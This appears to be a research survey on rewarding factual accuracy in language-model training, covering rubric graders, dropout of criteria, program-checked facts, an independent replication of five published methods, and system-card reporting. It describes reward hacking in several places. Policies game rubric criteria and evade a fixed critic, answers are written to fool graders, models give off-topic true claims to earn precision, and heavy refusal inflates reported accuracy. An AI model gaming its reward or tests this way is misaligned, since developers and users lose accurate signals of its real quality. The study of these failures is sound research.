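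They trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the models' answers to other questions. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Best score (%) | Late score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
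| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. A developer who ended ordinary training at its best point would have a model that scores higher than the late average with or without dropout, but finding that point takes a judge that costs 20 times as much as the training grader. The stronger judge also scored answers against rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether dropout reduces errors that no criterion covers.

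Repeated criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and each copy has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. Its late score in medicine was 27.0%, lower than with no change, perhaps because it put more weight on the criteria that the policy was learning to game.

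### Letting a program check the facts

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make graders harder to fool. If a criterion requires the year Tolland's bridge opened, a language model copies the year from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct year, 1968. The model isn't shown the correct year because it might then report that year even when the answer doesn't contain it. A language model still judges criteria that a program can't check. The reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion, so extra detail can't make up for a serious omission.

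Yu and colleagues tested the grader on answers designed to deserve no credit. When answers discussed a problem without giving a final answer, the grader wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time, rising to 15.1% without the program and 15.7% when it could see the correct values. On answers written to deceive the grader, the corresponding rates were 18.0%, 21.2% and 22.4%. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% in all three setups, so a developer who tested only those answers would have missed the difference.

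The trained models scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 tests than models rewarded only for the final answer. But the tests were about images, charts and documents, and most had short answers. In a biography, a program could check only the facts the rubric covers.

### Changing the criteria during training

*CARE* (2026) distinguishes flawed criteria, which contain a loophole, from incomplete rubrics, which don't cover a new form of gaming. Developers can fix both faults by revising the rubric as the policy learns. *AMARIS* (2026) instructs a language model to do this. When a report on recent answers shows reward hacking, the model rewrites the exploited wording and adds a penalty, which is larger if the same trick has appeared before. The research assistant DR Tulu keeps adding rules against bad behaviour seen in training, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation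 to Structured Criteria* (2026). *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise criteria and reweight groups of criteria, while *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects before training begins.

Revising the rubric should help with visible tricks such as repetitive disclaimers. It is less promising for factual errors, because a rule against an error can be written only after the error is noticed, and a model that fails to detect a wrong dose when grading is unlikely to detect it when revising the rubric.

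In *RLAC*, a critic names an answer's most likely error and a separate checker tests it, which in effect creates a new criterion for every answer. In a programming task, as with biographies, the policy learned to get past a fixed critic. The share of that critic's tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. But well-chosen criteria still need a reliable grader. When the researchers replaced the fact-checker's verdicts on biographies with random ones, the policy's factual precision ended at 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% it had before training.

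### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would change the rubrics while keeping the grader fixed, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes two such changes. In one, a language model increases the weight of criteria that forbid something. The other adds two general criteria to every rubric, requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct.

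A full test would train some copies of one model on the original rubrics and others on the same rubrics with, say, half of the weight moved to criteria that forbid errors and padding. It would pair each set of rubrics with a weak grader, a strong grader, and the strong grader with search results to check claims against, and repeat each run several times. Doctors who hadn't seen the rubrics would then compare the answers and count the false claims, both in total and as a share of all claims.

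The third grader is needed because a rule against false statements is a general criterion, and Farrow and colleagues found that the choice of grader mattered much more with general criteria than with specific ones. If moving the weight alone makes the model trained with the strong grader better than the original, the rubrics were at fault. If moving the weight helps only when the grader has search results, the problem was the grader's lack of knowledge. If neither change helps but grouping the criteria does, the main problem is adding them up.

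## Do the reported gains survive independent testing?

Most of the gains described so far were reported by the people who designed the reward, who usually also chose the model, the test questions and the grader. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods and compared them under the same conditions. None reproduced in full, and none clearly made the model more factual than it was before training. This seriously challenges the published claims, although some of the rebuilt versions had far less training than the originals.

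### Five methods and what they reward

- FLAME (2024) favours answers with higher factual precision when a request calls for facts, and answers with a higher general quality score when it doesn't.
- FactAlign (2024) labels an answer good if its F1@100, computed with SAFE, beats a threshold set at the model's own average, and it labels each sentence too.
- KnowRL (2026) gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, plus terms for format and for true statements in the reasoning.
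- FactGRPO is the name that Amatya and colleagues give to the reward of Chen and colleagues, which combines precision with a small bonus for relevance.
- FAITH (2026) estimates from repeated samples whether the model knows the answer, writes that estimate into the prompt, and adds a reward between −2 and 2 that depends on it.

FLAME and FactAlign train on answers that the developers collect and score before each round. The other three use reinforcement learning, which scores new answers as the policy generates them.

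KnowRL's reward for refusing is generous. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is more than the 1 point for refusing only if p is above two thirds.

### Repeating the original experiments

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat the original experiment for each method. In the table, "ordinary training" means the same two training stages without FLAME's measures to improve factual accuracy.

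| Method | Measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain in biography FActScore over ordinary training (points) | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary training on AlpacaEval (%) | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100 after retraining (points) | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | Right answers among attempted SimpleQA questions, released model (%) | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
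| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| FAITH | Gain in precision from reinforcement learning (points) | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Independent testing reproduced about half of FLAME's published gain in accuracy, but did not support its claim that helpfulness did not decline. The test used substitutes for the original reward models, which were never released, and for the original judge, which has been retired. These substitutes may explain part of the difference.

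FactAlign gave mixed results. The model its developers released scored 2.7 points higher than the model it started from, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The model that Amatya and colleagues trained got worse. They left out the general preference data that the original method mixes in, and the FactAlign paper also reports a small drop without it. The gain therefore seems to depend on more than the reward.

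Independent testing reproduced KnowRL's score, but the score was misleading. Before training, the model attempted 449 of 500 questions and got 9 of those right (2.0%). The released model refused 93% of the questions and got 2 of the remaining 35 right (5.7%). The published measure leaves out refusals, so it rose even though the number of correct answers fell.

The FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Precision rose slightly and the number of supported claims fell. These scores are not comparable with the original ones, because the same Llama model had a precision of 35.8% in this test and 25.9% in the original before training.

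FAITH's rebuilt model almost never refused, although the method had classed 17% to 56% of the questions in each test as beyond its knowledge.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to the developers of all five methods about mismatches between their papers and their released materials. Only the FAITH team had replied by publication, supplying some missing data and confirming that a settings file was lost. Such mismatches can determine the outcome of a replication. KnowRL's released settings use a learning rate ten times the one in its paper, and every run at that higher rate ended with the model refusing almost everything.

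### The same model and the same tests

For the second stage, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method, again using small adapters. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 requests for biographies and 253 requests from AlpacaFact. They used VeriScore to check the long answers against web search results. The table shows the scores for the biographies. The filtered scores give no credit for supported claims that a language model judged irrelevant.

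| Training | Claims | Supported claims | Precision (%) | Filtered precision (%) | Filtered F1@20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

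Only two improvements across the four tests were statistically significant. One was FAITH's filtered precision, which was high because the model wrote almost nothing. The other was FactGRPO's filtered F1, which was 1.7 points above the untrained model's but was no longer significant when K rose from 20 to 23. Both methods also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH.

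The rewards may have contributed little to these results, good or bad. Four of the methods begin by fine-tuning the model on example answers, and Amatya and colleagues also tested the models after this step, before reinforcement learning. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA had already fallen to 23.6%. Its unfiltered F1 on biographies was 39.4%, compared with 38.3% after reinforcement learning. FAITH's examples were short answers to quiz questions, and fine-tuning on them had already cut the average biography from 274 words to 3.

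For most of the models, training also did little to raise the reward they were trained on. FactGRPO's average reward barely changed over the 400 steps, and FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers slightly higher than the FLAME-trained model's. If training doesn't raise a reward, the experiment can't show how raising it affects the answers.

### True claims about the wrong subject

Filler claims appeared in about 40% of the long answers from every method except FAITH. Removing them from the supported claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on AlpacaFact.

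Some answers were almost entirely about the wrong subject. When asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, a FactGRPO model trained without the relevance bonus gave facts about Kiri Te Kanawa, a famous soprano. The answer still earned 0.67 for precision. An answer to a request about a humorist named Shaolin described the Shaolin Temple instead and earned 0.84. The relevance bonus is worth at most 0.1, so it could not have outweighed these scores.

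Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. The reward permits it, but their figures don't show that training made it more common. The filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from the untrained model's biographies and 1.1 from FactGRPO's. On AlpacaFact, the averages were 4.0 and 4.4. Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence of reward hacking in their own longer runs, where rewarding precision and detail but not relevance lowered the win rate.

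### How much the measuring method matters

Some choices in the test changed the scores by more than training did, even though the answers stayed the same:

| Choice | Score affected | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Check claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Untrained model's precision, biographies | 35.1 → 14.0 |
| Remove irrelevant claims | Untrained model's precision, biographies | 35.1 → 28.3 |
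| Raise K from 5 to 29 | Untrained model's F1@K, biographies | 44.2 → 33.1 |
| Leave out answers with no claims instead of scoring them zero | FAITH's precision, AlpacaFact | 10.1 → 78.1 |
| Replace GPT-4o with an open model as judge | Untrained model's accuracy, TruthfulQA | 41.6 → 46.6 |

The values of K are plausible. They are median claim counts, and adding five versions of the FAITH model, which makes almost no claims, to the comparison was enough to lower the median to 5.

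Changing the evidence source changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. FactGRPO's precision was slightly below the untrained model's when claims were checked against web search, but significantly above it when they were checked against Wikipedia. The finding that no method clearly helped therefore depends partly on the choice of web search. Web search is probably the fairer source, since the Wikipedia passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, and a true fact about someone's life is often missing from their Wikipedia article.

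The checker makes mistakes too. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed with each other on whether web evidence supported a claim 78% of the time. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates held for the untrained model's biographies, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a real one of about 57%:

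0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57

These rates are only a rough guide, because the sample deliberately included equal numbers of different kinds of claim, and the rates exclude claims on which the two people disagreed. Still, wrongly rejecting so many claims is a concern when the checker also supplies the reward, because training would then penalize many statements that the evidence supports.

The relevance filter erred in the same direction. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops of 4 to 15 points overstate the amount of filler.

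### What a small replication can't settle

The comparison detected a difference of 1.7 points, so a 20-point improvement in biography precision, like the one Chen and colleagues published, would have been obvious. This is good evidence that these methods don't produce such large gains with small adapters and short training runs.

It is much weaker evidence about the methods as published. Chen and colleagues updated all of the model's weights over roughly 3,700 steps. The comparison covered only a tenth of that training, and the reward stayed flat throughout, so nobody can tell whether the full run would have reproduced the published result. FLAME's central idea is to fine-tune a model on its own answers so that it doesn't learn to state unfamiliar facts, but Amatya and colleagues reused example answers from a different and larger model, Llama-2-70B.

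The comparison included only one training run per method, so an unlucky run could account for some of the small differences. It also used a single model size, so the results can't show whether larger models would benefit. It didn't cover Binary RAR, rubrics, entailment rewards or rewards for specificity.

*Only Say What You Know* retested Binary RAR, and Xie and colleagues retested Li and Ng's sentence-level reward. Both retests were also less encouraging than the original results. But both teams were proposing rival methods, so they had less reason than a neutral tester to get the best results from the older ones.

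### What developers report about deployed models

Developers publish factuality figures in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) uses a grading model with web access to measure the share of claims that contain an error and the share of answers that contain at least one. The prompts were chosen to be hard and include fact-heavy requests, conversations in which users had reported an error, and medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets.

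That is a large improvement, but the card doesn't attribute it to any particular reward. It also doesn't report the number of claims per answer, the rate of refusals or the relevance of the claims alongside the error rates. The number of claims matters most for the share of answers that contain an error. According to Aigazine, a news site, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in OpenAI's tests, while 5.8% of its answers contained a major error. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims contains an error 7.7% of the time and an answer with five claims 3.9% of the time. A model could therefore roughly halve its error rate per answer by making half as many claims.

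The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September, reports the rate per answer but not per claim. It also includes a useful measure of how often the model repeats a specific error that a user had flagged. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, but without a claim count, readers can't tell how much of the improvement in the per-answer rate came from making fewer claims.

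The headline figure for Astra also changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's launch post gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in one version and about a fifth in the other. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and settings, but a few points is as large as Astra's rate itself. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to her that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

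Anthropic does report abstention, at least for short questions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. Reporting only one of these counts would have made the change look like either progress or a decline. But results on short questions are weak evidence of how much detail a model leaves out of a biography.

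### Requirements for a convincing test

A convincing test would train each method in full, as published, with settings approved by its original developers. Before judging the answers, the testers should confirm that the reward rose during training, because otherwise they can't tell a failed method from an unfinished training run. They should repeat each run several times on models of at least two sizes. They should also test each model after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the example answers.

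The final grader should differ from the one that supplied the reward. Testers should decide in advance on K, the sources of evidence and how to treat empty answers. They should report results with both web search and a reference text. People who don't know which model wrote each answer should check a random sample of claims, including many that the grader rejected, because most of its mistakes were among those.

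For each result, testers should report the number of claims that are both supported and relevant, the number of false claims, the refusal rate and some measure of specificity. They should also ask the untrained model for shorter, more cautious answers and compare those with the trained model's answers at the same length. If the untrained model's answers are then as accurate and detailed as the trained model's, training with the reward has not improved on prompting.
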